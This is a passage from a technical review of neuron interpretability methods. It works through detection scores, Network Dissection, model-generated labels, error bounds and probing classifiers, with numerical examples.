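The paper's strongest argument is that most of the neurons' detections are false alarms. Neuron 3290 had the highest informedness, 0.91 for Monarchs. At the threshold that gave this score, according to the paper, over 99% of the images that made it fire were not Monarchs. For every neuron studied, at least 96% of detections at its best threshold were wrong.

The paper calls this share the "false-alarm rate", although its methods section defines that term as the share of negatives on which a neuron fires. The two numbers differ greatly here. Recall can't exceed 1, so an informedness of 0.91 requires a false-alarm rate of 0.09 or less by the methods section's definition. This means neuron 3290 stayed below its threshold on at least 91% of the images that weren't Monarchs.

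So many of its detections can still be wrong because Monarchs are rare. If p is the share of positives in the dataset, R is recall and F is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

A neuron with a recall of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.04, tested on 721,536 images that include 1,241 Monarchs, would fire on about 1,179 Monarchs and 28,800 other images, so about 96% of its detections would be wrong. If half of the images were Monarchs, about 96% of the same neuron's detections would be correct. Similarly, when doctors screen for a rare disease, most positive results can be false even if the test is good.

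The counts also rule out the figure of "over 99%" for the share of neuron 3290's detections that are wrong. With an informedness of 0.91, that share is highest when recall is 1 and the false-alarm rate is 0.09. The neuron would then fire on all 1,241 Monarchs and about 64,800 other images, so about 98.1% of its detections would be wrong. The paper also gives "over 99%" for fc6.1199, where the maximum is about 98.7%. Both figures are in the accepted, peer-reviewed manuscript. Correcting them changes little by itself, since a neuron that is wrong in 98% of its detections is still wrong nearly every time it fires.

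But this reflects how rare Monarchs are more than how well the neuron separates them from other things. Recall at perfect precision also depends partly on the size of the dataset. With about 720,000 negatives, one odd photograph, such as a picture labeled "daisy" with a Monarch sitting on the flower, is enough to raise the threshold. The researchers therefore repeated the measurement allowing 5% of detections to be wrong, and recall was still low. That result, and the 72 Monarchs for which fc6.1199 had zero activation, are better evidence that the neurons were incomplete detectors.

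### How strict a detector has to be

The researchers in the AlexNet study acknowledge that whether these neurons count as detectors is partly a matter of degree. The strictest standard would require perfect recall and no false alarms. A more lenient one would require only that, at some threshold, the neuron fires on most members of the category and most of its detections are correct. The researchers thought an even lower standard might be defensible, but not one that would accept a neuron with 8% recall at perfect precision.

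Rarity also affects the lenient standard. A neuron with a recall of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.04 easily passes the first half, because it detects 1,179 Monarchs and misses 62. It fails the second half, which would require it to fire on fewer than about one in 600 of the other images. It would pass both halves if the dataset had equal numbers of Monarchs and other images.

Reporting recall and the false-alarm rate is therefore more useful than arguing over terminology. Neither rate changes just because a category becomes rarer, and readers can use the two to calculate precision for whatever mixture of inputs they care about. The false-alarm rate still depends on which inputs are chosen as negatives.

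### Testing the scores

When a concept is rare, a neuron can have a high AUROC but low precision. For example, a neuron with a recall of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.04 has an AUROC of at least 0.91, even if the concept is so rare that 96% of the neuron's detections are wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) looked for weaknesses of this kind in 18 scores.

They start with a toy neuron that fires on pets. The dataset has two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron fires on the dogs and the cat. Precision is 1 for "pet" but also for "animal", because everything that makes the neuron fire is an animal. Recall is 1 for "pet" but also for "dog" and "cat", because the neuron fires on every dog and cat in the dataset. Only "pet" has an IoU of 1, compared with 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

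Two tests generalise this example. Both start with a concept that fits the neuron. The first randomly removes half of the concept's positive labels, which makes it too narrow. The second adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, which makes it too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues ran them on neurons and other units from image and language models, and counted how often each score fell by more than 0.001. (They predict the neuron from the concept rather than the concept from the neuron, so their "recall" is precision here, and their "precision" is recall.) The table gives their results next to the scores for the invented neuron A.

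| Score | A, half the labels removed | A, labels doubled | Real units whose score fell, half removed | Real units whose score fell, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.50 | 1 | 98.7% | 0% |
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Informedness | 0.95 | 0.50 | 64.2% | 99.5% |
| AUROC | 0.97 | 0.75 | 52.8% | 99.99% |
| Average precision | 0.50 | 0.60 | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 93.6% | 99.8% |
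| Correlation | 0.69 | 0.67 | 99.4% | 99.9% |

AUROC and informedness fail the first test mainly when the concept is rare. If A's concept applied to one input in 1,000, removing half of its labels would lower A's AUROC from 1 to 0.99975. The raw difference in means also failed this test. IoU, correlation and F1 passed both tests. F1 is a common score that always ranks neurons in the same order as IoU. Average precision passed on real units, but it fails in theory when exactly half of the inputs are positive, because doubling the labels then makes every input positive and every detection correct.

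Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also used neurons whose concepts they knew, such as those in output layers, to check how reliably each score ranked the correct concepts above the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation came first with 0.88. IoU got 0.81, AUROC 0.76, average precision 0.69 and precision 0.67. The standardised difference in means ranks neurons for any one concept in the same order as correlation, so this result supports using it too.

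### Recent uses

Researchers still use AUROC to label neurons. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how ESM-3 and ESM-C, two models that predict hidden amino acids in proteins, complete a segment that occurs twice in the same protein. They selected the neurons that mattered most for this task (3,394 in ESM-3, or 1.7% of the total) and computed each neuron's AUROC for a list of concepts, including the 20 single amino acids, groups of chemically similar ones, and whether a position lies inside a repeated segment. They labeled each neuron with the concept that had the highest AUROC.

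Single amino acids were the most common label. In the middle and later layers, many neurons matched the repeated segments instead. Among neurons with an AUROC of at least 0.75, several in ESM-3 detected amino acids that disrupt spiral structures in proteins, but none in ESM-C did. This may be because ESM-3 was also trained on protein structures.

Very different neurons can have the same AUROC. Suppose an amino acid makes up 5% of all positions. A neuron that fires on half of the amino acid's occurrences and nowhere else has an AUROC of 0.75, and so does a neuron that fires on all of those occurrences and on half of the other positions. The first neuron has a precision of 100%, and the second has a precision under 10%.

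A narrow label can also score almost as well as a correct, broader one. Pomerants and colleagues show a neuron that responds strongly to both isoleucine and valine, which often replace each other in evolution. If each made up 5% of positions, a neuron that responded to exactly these two would have an AUROC of 1 for the pair and 0.97 for isoleucine alone, so a little noise could lead researchers to choose the wrong label.

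Mutual information has a recent use too. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, applied it to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Their tables described emergency patients, the model predicted outcomes such as admission to intensive care, and the concepts were diagnostic codes. For each neuron and code, they computed two scores:

surprisal = −log(share of neurons with at least as much mutual information about the code)

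selectivity = surprisal for this code / sum of the neuron's surprisals for all codes.

In the four-neuron network, A and B tie for first place, so half of the neurons have at least as much mutual information as they do, and both get −log(0.5) = 0.69 (using natural logarithms). C gets −log(0.75) = 0.29, and D gets 0. These scores depend only on the order of the neurons, not on the actual amounts of information, 0.47 and 0.03 bits. TabPFN has 2,304 neurons in the layers studied, so the neuron that ranks first for a code always gets the maximum score, log(2,304) = 7.74, even if it carries almost no information about the code.

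Selectivity avoids part of this problem by comparing a neuron's rank for one code with its ranks for the others. Knauer and Rodner's highest value was 0.73, for a neuron in the last layer and the code for congenital malformations. The neuron ranked fifth among the 2,304 neurons for that code, which gives it a surprisal of 6.13. The best neuron–code pair was statistically significant for two of the four prediction tasks. The significance tests assume that scores are independent across neurons and codes, which is doubtful when neurons share a layer and some codes are subcategories of others. No neuron came close to a selectivity of 1, so Knauer and Rodner concluded that they had found no grandmother cells. Selectivity also tends to be higher when the list of concepts is shorter, so values from lists of different lengths are not comparable.

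## Finding the concept that best describes a given neuron

Researchers can also start from a neuron and look through a list of concepts for the one that fits it best. Pomerants and colleagues did this when they gave each protein neuron the label with the highest AUROC. Yan and colleagues write every search of this kind as one formula:

ĉ = the concept c in the list C with the highest sim(f, c; D),

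where f is the neuron, D is the probing dataset and sim is any score for how well they match, such as accuracy, IoU or AUROC. They describe the search as machine learning run roughly in reverse. In training, people fix the labels and an algorithm looks for a network that reproduces them. Here the network is fixed and the algorithm looks for labels.

The formula returns a concept for every neuron, including neurons that match nothing on the list. How much a label means therefore depends on where the list came from, which score was used to choose the concept, and whether anyone tested the label afterwards.

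### Network Dissection

The original version of Network Dissection, from 2017, compared the maps of convolutional filters with pixels that people had labeled. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, used a segmentation model instead, which is a second network that marks the pixels belonging to each object, part, material or colour. The method has four steps:

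1. Run the network on a set of images and enlarge each filter's map to the size of the image.
2. Find the threshold that the filter exceeds at 1% of all positions in all images. The positions above it are the filter's active region.
3. For each concept, compute the IoU between the active region and the pixels labeled with that concept.
4. Label the filter with the concept that has the highest IoU, and accept the label if the IoU is at least 4%.

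Bau and colleagues applied this to a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, using a list of 1,825 concepts. The 512 filters in the last convolutional layer matched 51 different object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Some concepts, such as "airplane", matched more than one filter. Two layers earlier, the filters matched fewer object classes (28) but more parts (25).

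A cut-off of 4% is lenient. If a concept covers 1% of all pixels, an IoU of 4% means that only about 8% of the filter's active region lies on the concept. The cut-off is still well above chance, since an active region scattered at random would have an IoU of 1% or less with any concept. Fixing the active region at 1% of all pixels also limits the scores of large concepts. If buildings covered 30% of all pixels, even a filter that was active only on buildings would have an IoU of 3.3% and fail the cut-off.

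Filter 150 matched "airplane" with an IoU of 9.0%, although the network had never been given that label. Its training categories included airfields, hangars and runways, which don't always contain airplanes. Bau and colleagues then tested the filter on ImageNet, which has two airplane categories among its 1,000. A single threshold on the filter's highest activation in each image separated airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positives on which the neuron fires and the share of negatives on which it doesn't. Guessing gives 50%, and 85.6% corresponds to an informedness of 0.71. Filter 150 is therefore a fairly good detector, but airplanes are rare in ImageNet, which lowers its precision, as rarity did for the Monarch neurons. If both shares were 85.6%, only about 1% of the filter's detections in ImageNet would be airplanes.

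The method also works on networks that generate images. Bau and colleagues compared each filter's active region with the picture the network produced. In a network that generates kitchens, a middle layer had the most matches, with 41 filters for parts of objects and 19 for whole objects. One filter's activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the picture would contain a large window, although the network sometimes generated windows when that filter was inactive.

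### Combinations of concepts

A single concept can't fully describe a polysemantic neuron, such as one that fires for both cats and cars. Mu and Andreas extended Network Dissection in 2020 to search for concepts combined with AND, OR and NOT.

If "pet" is missing from the list, the best single concept for the toy neuron that fires on two dogs and a cat but on none of the other three animals is "dog", with an IoU of 0.67. "Dog OR cat" and "animal AND NOT (bear OR monkey OR flamingo)" both have an IoU of 1. We can't tell from the six images which of these two labels is right, because they differ only on other animals, such as a hamster, which the second label includes and the first doesn't.

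Combinations also make the list much longer, since 1,825 concepts can form about 6.7 million combinations of the forms "A AND B", "A OR B" and "A AND NOT B". The best combination never scores lower than the best single concept, because the search can still choose the single concept. A higher score is therefore weak evidence for a combination unless it also scores higher on images not used in the search.

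*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes two later variants. The earlier method explained only a neuron's highest activations, so Clustered Compositional Explanations divides the activations into five ranges and finds a combination of concepts for each. Linear Explanations uses weighted sums of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", to predict how strongly the neuron responds as well as whether it does.

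Logical combinations also help to classify wrong labels. If a neuron fires for "dog OR cat", the label "dog" is too narrow. If it fires only for flying birds, the label "bird" is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores on these two errors. They first made labels too broad with random additions, then repeated that test with real broader categories and got essentially the same results.

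### Labels proposed by other models

Labeling pixels is expensive, so many newer methods get their concepts from other AI models. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, to compare each image with 20,000 common English words. It then looks for a word that fits the images that activate the neuron better than it fits images in general. A simplified version of its score is

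WPMI = average over active images of [log c(x) − λ log c̄],

where c(x) is the probability that the word fits image x, c̄ is the average of that probability over all images, and λ sets how heavily the score penalises common concepts. Suppose λ is 1, and "room" has a probability of 0.9 on every active image and 0.6 on average. Its score is log(0.9 / 0.6) = 0.41. If "bathroom" has a probability of only 0.5 on the active images but 0.05 on average, it scores log(0.5 / 0.05) = 2.3 and wins. Without the penalty, "room" would win for almost any neuron that responds to something indoors.

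Other methods have a model write the description, so they don't need a list of concepts. MILAN trains a small model to describe the images that activate a neuron most. Describe-and-Dissect uses existing language models for the same task. MAIA gives a language model tools to inspect those images, generate new ones and edit them. For neurons inside language models, Bills and colleagues (2023) gave a written description to another language model and had it predict the neuron's activation at each token. They scored the description by the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

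### Labels from background knowledge

In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) took their concepts from a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia categories. They studied 64 neurons near the end of an image network that recognises ten kinds of scene. For each neuron, they collected the images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activated it to at most 20%. A program for "concept induction", a form of logical reasoning, then used existing labels for the objects in each image to search the hierarchy for a description that fits the first group but not the second.

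The program measures success by coverage, the share of images that a description puts in the correct group. Coverage was above 0.96 for every neuron that activated at all, including neurons whose labels later failed badly. "Fire hydrant" had a coverage of 0.99 for neuron 20, but only 5.7% of new pictures of fire hydrants activated the neuron. Coverage is probably this high because few images bring a neuron close to its maximum activation. If only 10 images in 1,000 do, a description that fits no image has a coverage of 0.99.

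The researchers therefore tested the labels on new images from Google. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) did the same for labels from CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4 in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis*. They gave GPT-4 lists of the objects in the high- and low-activation images and asked what distinguished the two groups. The table shows four of the neurons. Each cell gives the label, then the percentage of that label's images that activated the neuron, then the percentage of other labels' images that did.

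| Neuron | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cross walk: 88.7 / 28.9 | restaurants: 32.1 / 33.9 | street scene: 92.1 / 29.9 |
| 8 | shower stall and cistern: 100 / 53.2 | restaurants: 24.3 / 38.0 | bathroom: 98.8 / 47.9 |
| 14 | rocking horse and rocker: 54.7 / 47.8 | file: 54.4 / 69.9 | living room: 82.3 / 65.1 |
| 54 | skyscraper: 98.7 / 70.4 | dining: 13.7 / 62.9 | home interior: 26.1 / 63.2 |

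(The captions define activation as at least 80% of the neuron's maximum, but a follow-up paper lists the same percentages for any activation above zero. Only the second definition fits the average activations.)

A label passed this stage if at least 80% of its own images activated the neuron. For the second stage, the researchers used a fifth of the images, which they had set aside, to test statistically whether the neuron responded differently to the label's images than to the others. GPT-4's label "bathroom" passed the test easily for neuron 8, which fired on 100% of bathroom images and 44.1% of the others. Some of those others came from searches for "bathroom interior" and "toilet brush", so the true false-alarm rate is probably lower. For neuron 14, "living room" narrowly passed the first stage but failed the second. The neuron fired on 78.0% of living room images and 67.5% of the others,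 and if the label made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance 44% of the time (p = 0.44).

Dalal and colleagues report that 25 of the neurons had GPT-4 labels that passed both stages, compared with 19 for concept induction and 8 for CLIP-Dissect. (The GPT-4 figure should probably be 26, because one of its two failures has a z-score of −2.4, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.016, not the printed 0.164.) They still favour concept induction, partly because it produced more distinct labels, while GPT-4 often repeated broad ones such as "living room" and "kitchen".

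A neuron can pass both stages without being specific to its label. Neuron 43 passed as a detector of the central reservation on a road, although it also fired on 85% of other images. In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024), raising the activation threshold to 40% of the neuron's maximum reduced this to 19.7%. Combining neurons also reduced false detections. Neuron 22 alone fired on 54.9% of images without skyscrapers, while neurons 22, 54 and 63 fired together on only 29.1% of them. The three still fired together on 95.4% of skyscraper images.

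In the same paper, the researchers mistake a false-alarm rate for the share of detections that are wrong. A "buffet" neuron exceeded a fifth of its maximum activation on 12.4% of images without a buffet, and they conclude that at most about 12.4% of its detections would be wrong. But if one image in 100 showed a buffet, about 92% of the neuron's detections would be wrong, even if it never missed a buffet.

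### The best of many candidates

The top-scoring concept can match a neuron well purely by chance, especially if the list is long and the concepts are rare. Suppose a neuron fires at random on 5% of images, and researchers compare it with 1,000 unrelated concepts, each present in ten images. For any one concept, the chance that the neuron fires on at least four of the ten images is about 0.1%. On average, about one of the 1,000 concepts will reach that level, so the search may well return a concept with a recall of 40% even though the neuron detects nothing. If each concept were present in 1,000 images instead, the highest recall would usually be only about 7%.

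Yan and colleagues calculated how large such errors can be. For one concept chosen in advance, the accuracy measured on n random images is within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the true accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ. To cover a list of |C| concepts, they allow each concept a failure probability of δ/|C|. The probability that any of them fails is then at most the sum, δ. This step is called a union bound, and it gives

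error in accuracy ≤ √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

for every concept on the list at once. For AUROC, the bound also depends on ρ, the share of images that have the concept:

error in AUROC ≤ √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) ).

With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and 95% confidence, ln(2 × 1,000 / 0.05) is 10.6. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives a bound of 0.023 for accuracy. The bound for AUROC is 0.077 if a tenth of the images have the concept and 0.73 if one in 1,000 does. A bound of 0.73 is useless because AUROC only runs from 0 to 1.

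The search can also pick the wrong concept if its estimate is too high for one concept and too low for another. The guaranteed margin of error for the chosen concept is therefore twice as wide as for a single concept's score. Its true score is within 0.046 of the best available for accuracy, and within 0.15 for AUROC when every concept has a frequency of one in ten.

Testing a longer list of concepts raises the bound only slightly, because the bound grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. The bound for accuracy is 0.014 for a single concept and 0.031 for 6.7 million combinations. The number of positives matters far more for AUROC. Among the 10,000 images, a concept that appears in one in ten has 1,000 positives, while a concept that appears in one in 1,000 has ten. Researchers would need about 900,000 images to bring the bound for the rarer concept down to 0.077.

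The bound requires a finite list of candidate descriptions that doesn't depend on the probing images, so it doesn't cover descriptions that a language model writes after seeing those images. Testing a finished description on new images avoids the problem, because only one candidate is left.

### Why a tight bound can mislead

Accuracy has the tightest error bound of these scores, but it is a poor way to choose between rare concepts. Yan and colleagues simulated a neuron that fired on 5% of inputs and a concept present in one input in 1,000. The neuron fired on 90% of the inputs with the concept, and the concept's true accuracy was 0.9508. A concept that never applied would have an accuracy of 0.95, because it would match the neuron on the 95% of inputs where the neuron was silent. The difference of 0.0008 is far smaller than the error bound of 0.023.

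Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness in real networks. When they removed half of a correct concept's labels, accuracy fell noticeably for only 24% of the neurons and other units.

Yan and colleagues suggest using another score when AUROC is unreliable. In their simulations with the rare concept, precision and IoU had much smaller errors than AUROC and recall. But the simulated neuron's true IoU was only 0.018, so there was little room for a large error. With 10,000 images and 1,000 concepts, the bound for that IoU would be about 0.10, more than five times the true value. Collecting more positive examples seems better than changing the score.

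A tight bound only applies to similarity on the kind of data the researchers sampled. More X-rays from a single hospital, for example, won't help them tell whether a neuron responds to lung opacity or to that hospital's markings. The bound also doesn't show whether the network uses the neuron. In the four-neuron network, more data would only confirm that neuron A matches its concept, even though the next layer doesn't use A's output.

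### How stable the labels are

A label may also depend on which images are in the probing dataset. When Yan and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect on one neuron using datasets of between 100 and 50,000 images, the labels included "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage".

They measure this instability with the bootstrap. They draw a new dataset of the same size from the original, allowing repeats, and run the search again. After 100 runs, they count how often each concept won, collect the most frequent winners until these account for, say, 95 of the runs, and report that set instead of a single label. The network processes each image only once, so for CLIP-Dissect the 100 runs added only about 30% to the computing time.

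The table shows how often the most frequent label won, and how many labels it took on average to cover 90% of the runs.

| Network | Network Dissection: top label | Labels for 90% | CLIP-Dissect: top label | Labels for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 2.08 | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 1.34 | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 6.99 | 53.7% | 5.61 |

Network Dissection was more stable in two of the three networks, but in ConvNeXt-Base it assigned its most frequent label in just over a quarter of the runs. Reporting only one label per neuron for that network would hide a great deal of uncertainty.

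Yan and colleagues also derive a minimum probability that the set contains the right concept. They assume that this concept is on the list and that its true similarity exceeds that of every other concept by some margin. With accuracy as the score and the earlier 1,000 concepts and 10,000 images, the margin would have to be 0.046 for a single search to succeed with 95% probability. Near-synonyms are unlikely to differ by that much. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although all of them reuse the same images. If the original images are unrepresentative, the same wrong label can win every time.

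### Looking beyond the top activations

Many studies check labels by showing people the images that activate a neuron most and asking whether the label fits. This measures only precision among the top images, so it doesn't catch labels that are too broad.

Adding some random images doesn't fully solve the problem. Following earlier studies of language models, Oikarinen and colleagues computed correlation from 25 of the most activating inputs and 25 random ones. When they doubled the number of positive labels for a concept, this score fell for only 60% of units, versus nearly all units under ordinary sampling. For a rare concept, 25 random inputs will seldom include any of the extra positives that would show that the label is too broad. Scores based on generated images instead favour labels that are too narrow, because a picture made from the prompt "dog" may also contain grass but isn't labelled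 as grass.

To compute the correlation over all images, researchers need to know which ones contain the concept. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* estimates that having three people label every image would cost about $600 for one description of one neuron. Labeling a random sample would be cheaper, but a small sample may contain no examples of a rare concept. The researchers instead sampled more often from images where the neuron was active and an image-text model predicted the concept. They then gave each answer less weight the more likely its image was to be chosen, so that the estimate still described the whole dataset.

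Raters also make mistakes. In a small trial, paid volunteers were wrong about 13% of the time. If 50 images in 50,000 have a concept, raters with that error rate would mark about 44 of them correctly and about 6,500 others by mistake. A majority vote would count either two or three "yes" votes out of three as a definite yes. The researchers corrected for rater errors with Bayes' rule, which combines the votes with how likely the concept was beforehand. If that prior probability is 1%, two "yes" votes out of three raise it only to about 6%, while three out of three raise it to about 75%.

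The published version of this work, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), used crowd-sourced ratings to compare several labeling methods. The best had average correlations of only about 0.2. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which use recent language models, did no better than simpler methods. The researchers think this is partly because the two methods rely on the most activating images, which makes their descriptions too specific, and partly because the descriptions vary in quality. The study covered only a few models and a few layers, mostly late ones.

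A correlation of 0.2 is low, but the labels can still be related to the neurons. If a concept is present in 1% of images, a correlation of 0.2 means that the neuron's average activation is two standard deviations higher on those images than on the rest. A neuron can respond much more strongly to lizards than to other things, even though nearly all of the variation in its activation comes from images without lizards. "Lizard" would then be a correct but very incomplete description of the neuron.

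## Probing classifiers and what their weights show

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from a network's activations, while the network stays fixed. Unlike the scores so far, it uses many neurons together. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain the information it needed. Many researchers also read the probe's weights as a measure of how strongly each neuron encodes the concept, but that inference is much less safe.

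### Training a linear probe

The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each neuron's activation h by a weight w, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

P(concept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

This is logistic regression. Training adjusts the weights to minimise −Σ log P(correct label), summed over the labelled inputs.

In the four-neuron network, a probe with a weight of 1 on B, −1 on D and 0 on the others computes B − D, which is 2 on every positive and −2 on every negative. It gives the correct label a probability of 0.88 each time. Doubling both weights raises this to 0.98, and there is always something to gain from making them larger still. Researchers therefore add a penalty on large weights, which also discourages the probe from fitting accidents of the training data. Three versions are common:

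- *L1*: loss = −Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁ Σ|w|
- *L2*: loss = −Σ log P(correct label) + λ₂ Σw²
- *Mixed* ("elastic net"): loss = −Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁ Σ|w| + λ₂ Σw²

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty.

L1 regularization sets many weights to exactly zero. Shrinking a weight from 0.01 to 0 lowers the L1 penalty as much as shrinking it from 1 to 0.99, so training removes neurons that contribute almost nothing to the probe's predictions. Under L2, removing a weight of 0.01 lowers the penalty by only 0.0001, so small weights usually remain.

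The penalties also differ in how they divide weight among correlated neurons. Suppose a layer contains two copies of neuron A, and their weights in the probe must sum to 1.

| Weights on the two copies | L1 cost | L2 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

If two neurons were exact copies, the L2 penalty would be lowest when they shared the weight equally, while the L1 penalty would be the same for any split. Real neurons always differ slightly, and L1 tends to put all the weight on the one with slightly larger activations or slightly less noise. A small change in the data can then move the weight to the other neuron. Combining the two penalties spreads weight across correlated neurons and still sets the weights of useless ones to zero.

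L1 regularization may leave out of the ranking a neuron that is almost as good as the one it kept. Under L2, ten copies of an excellent neuron each receive a tenth of the weight, so all ten may rank below a mediocre neuron that has no copies.

### From weights to a ranking

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, used the mixed penalty to rank neurons in recurrent translation and language models, which preceded today's transformers. They trained probes on 20,000 sentences to predict properties such as each word's part of speech. A probe for several labels has separate weights for each label, and the researchers ranked the neurons for a label by the absolute value of its weights. To rank neurons for a whole task, they started with the top neurons for each label that together held a small share of that label's total weight. They then raised the share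 step by step, adding new neurons to the list as they appeared.

The researchers set the strength of the penalty by hand. Without a penalty, the probe for English parts of speech was 94.0% accurate. They chose 0.00001 for both λ₁ and λ₂, which lowered its accuracy by about half a percentage point.

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, automated this choice. For each pair of penalty strengths they computed

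S = 0.5 × (top − bottom) − 0.5 × (unpenalised − penalised).

"Top" is the probe's accuracy using only the highest-ranked 20% of neurons, and "bottom" is its accuracy using only the lowest-ranked 20%. The second bracket is the accuracy lost to the penalty. The best penalty strengths separate the top neurons from the bottom ones without reducing the probe's accuracy.

With the chosen penalties, a probe for parts of speech in BERT was 96.0% accurate using all neurons, 90.2% using the top-ranked fifth, 28.5% using a random fifth and 16.9% using the bottom fifth. On a harder task, labeling each word's grammatical role in the sentence, the top fifth scored 75.1% and a random fifth 71.1%, so the ranking made little difference.

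The large gap for parts of speech is less impressive than it looks, because the search favours penalties that produce such gaps. The researchers also set neurons to zero inside a probe they had already trained, and removing the inputs with the largest weights will usually do the most damage to any linear classifier. The test therefore shows that the ranking describes the probe, but not that it describes BERT.

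### One concept, four sets of weights

The four-neuron network illustrates the problem. The table gives the weights a probe learns with a very weak penalty, scaled so that the probe's score is 1 higher on positives than on negatives. "Standardised" means the researcher first divided each neuron's activations by their standard deviation.

| Activations | Penalty | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
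| Raw | L1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Raw | L2 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0 | −0.22 |
| Standardised | L1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standardised | L2 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.04 |

All four probes classify every input correctly, but their weights point to different neurons. With an L1 penalty on raw activations, neuron A gets zero weight even though it matches the concept perfectly. B − D is 4 higher on positive inputs than on negative ones, so weights of 0.25 on B and −0.25 on D are enough, for a total absolute weight of 0.5. A is only 1 higher on positive inputs, so it would need a weight of 1 and incur twice the penalty.

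Standardising reverses this. A's standard deviation is 0.30, so standardising makes its activations more than three times as large, and a weight of 0.30 is enough. B and D have standard deviations of 4.18 and 4.00, so they now need weights of about 1.04 and 1.00, a total of about 2.0. Because A needs much less weight, the probe uses it and drops B and D.

D's weight on raw activations is especially misleading. D carries no information about the concept, but its weight ties with B's as the largest in magnitude because the probe uses D to cancel the effect of the lighting. The negative sign also doesn't mean that D is less active when the concept is present.

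Training the probe doesn't involve the next layer, so the probe would learn the same weights if that layer used only A. The next layer in this network does use B − D, but that is a coincidence and doesn't justify the probe's weight on D.

### Choosing neurons by how well they predict

Researchers can also look for the small group of neurons that best predicts the concept, without comparing weights. A k-sparse probe can use only k neurons. In the example, the best choice for k = 1 is A, whatever the scale of its activations, because the limit is on the number of neurons, not the size of their weights. If A were missing, a probe using the best single neuron would make many errors, while one using the best pair, B and D, would make none. Comparing accuracy at different values of k therefore shows how many neurons a probe needs.

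Finding the best group of neurons is hard. BERT has 768 neurons per layer, too many to try every group of 50. A greedy search starts with the best single neuron, then repeatedly adds whichever neuron helps most. Even this requires about 38,000 probes to reach 50 neurons, which is impractical if researchers have to train each probe separately.

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, solved this with a probe that they only have to train once. It works as follows:

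1. For each label v, such as past or present tense, fit a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to the activations of the words with that label. This requires each neuron's mean and the covariance between every pair of neurons.
2. For a new word with activations h, compute P(v | h) in proportion to P(v) × P(h | v), where P(v) is how common the label is and P(h | v) comes from the Gaussian.
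3. To get a probe for a smaller group of neurons, keep only their means and covariances and delete the rest. The result is the Gaussian for that group, so no further training is needed.
4. Add neurons greedily, each time choosing the one that most increases the log-probability of the correct labels on words that the researchers held back from training.

In the four-neuron network, this search would select A and stop. Without A, it would select B and then D, because D becomes useful once B is selected.

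The Gaussian probe can also find neurons that a linear probe misses. In the earlier thermometer example, comfortable and uncomfortable rooms have the same average temperature. A linear probe can't separate the groups with a single cut-off, but the Gaussian probe can tell many of the rooms apart because the Gaussian for comfortable rooms is narrower.

Across 36 languages, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that 35 of BERT's 768 neurons were enough on average to recover a reasonable share of the information about a grammatical attribute, and that adding more neurons helped less and less. For English, two neurons largely separated past from present tense. They suspected that choosing neurons by performance is more robust than choosing them by weight, because weights are sensitive to correlations between neurons, to the neurons' variance and to the penalty. The two copies of A support the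 point about correlations, and the table of weights for A, B, C and D supports the points about variance and the penalty.

Greedy selection, which adds the most helpful neuron at each step, can miss informative neurons. If two neurons are identical, the search picks one and ignores the other, which would add nothing. A neuron's absence from the list therefore doesn't mean it lacks the information. The search can also fail when neurons are informative only together. Suppose two neurons are each 1 or −1 at random, and the concept is present when they match. Neither neuron alone helps predict the concept, so the first step gives no reason to choose either.

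### Filters and patterns

Neuroimaging researchers ran into the problem with D earlier, because they also train classifiers on many signals at once and want to know where in the brain the information comes from. Haufe and colleagues worked out the general relationship in 2014. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, restate it for neural networks. They distinguish two directions:

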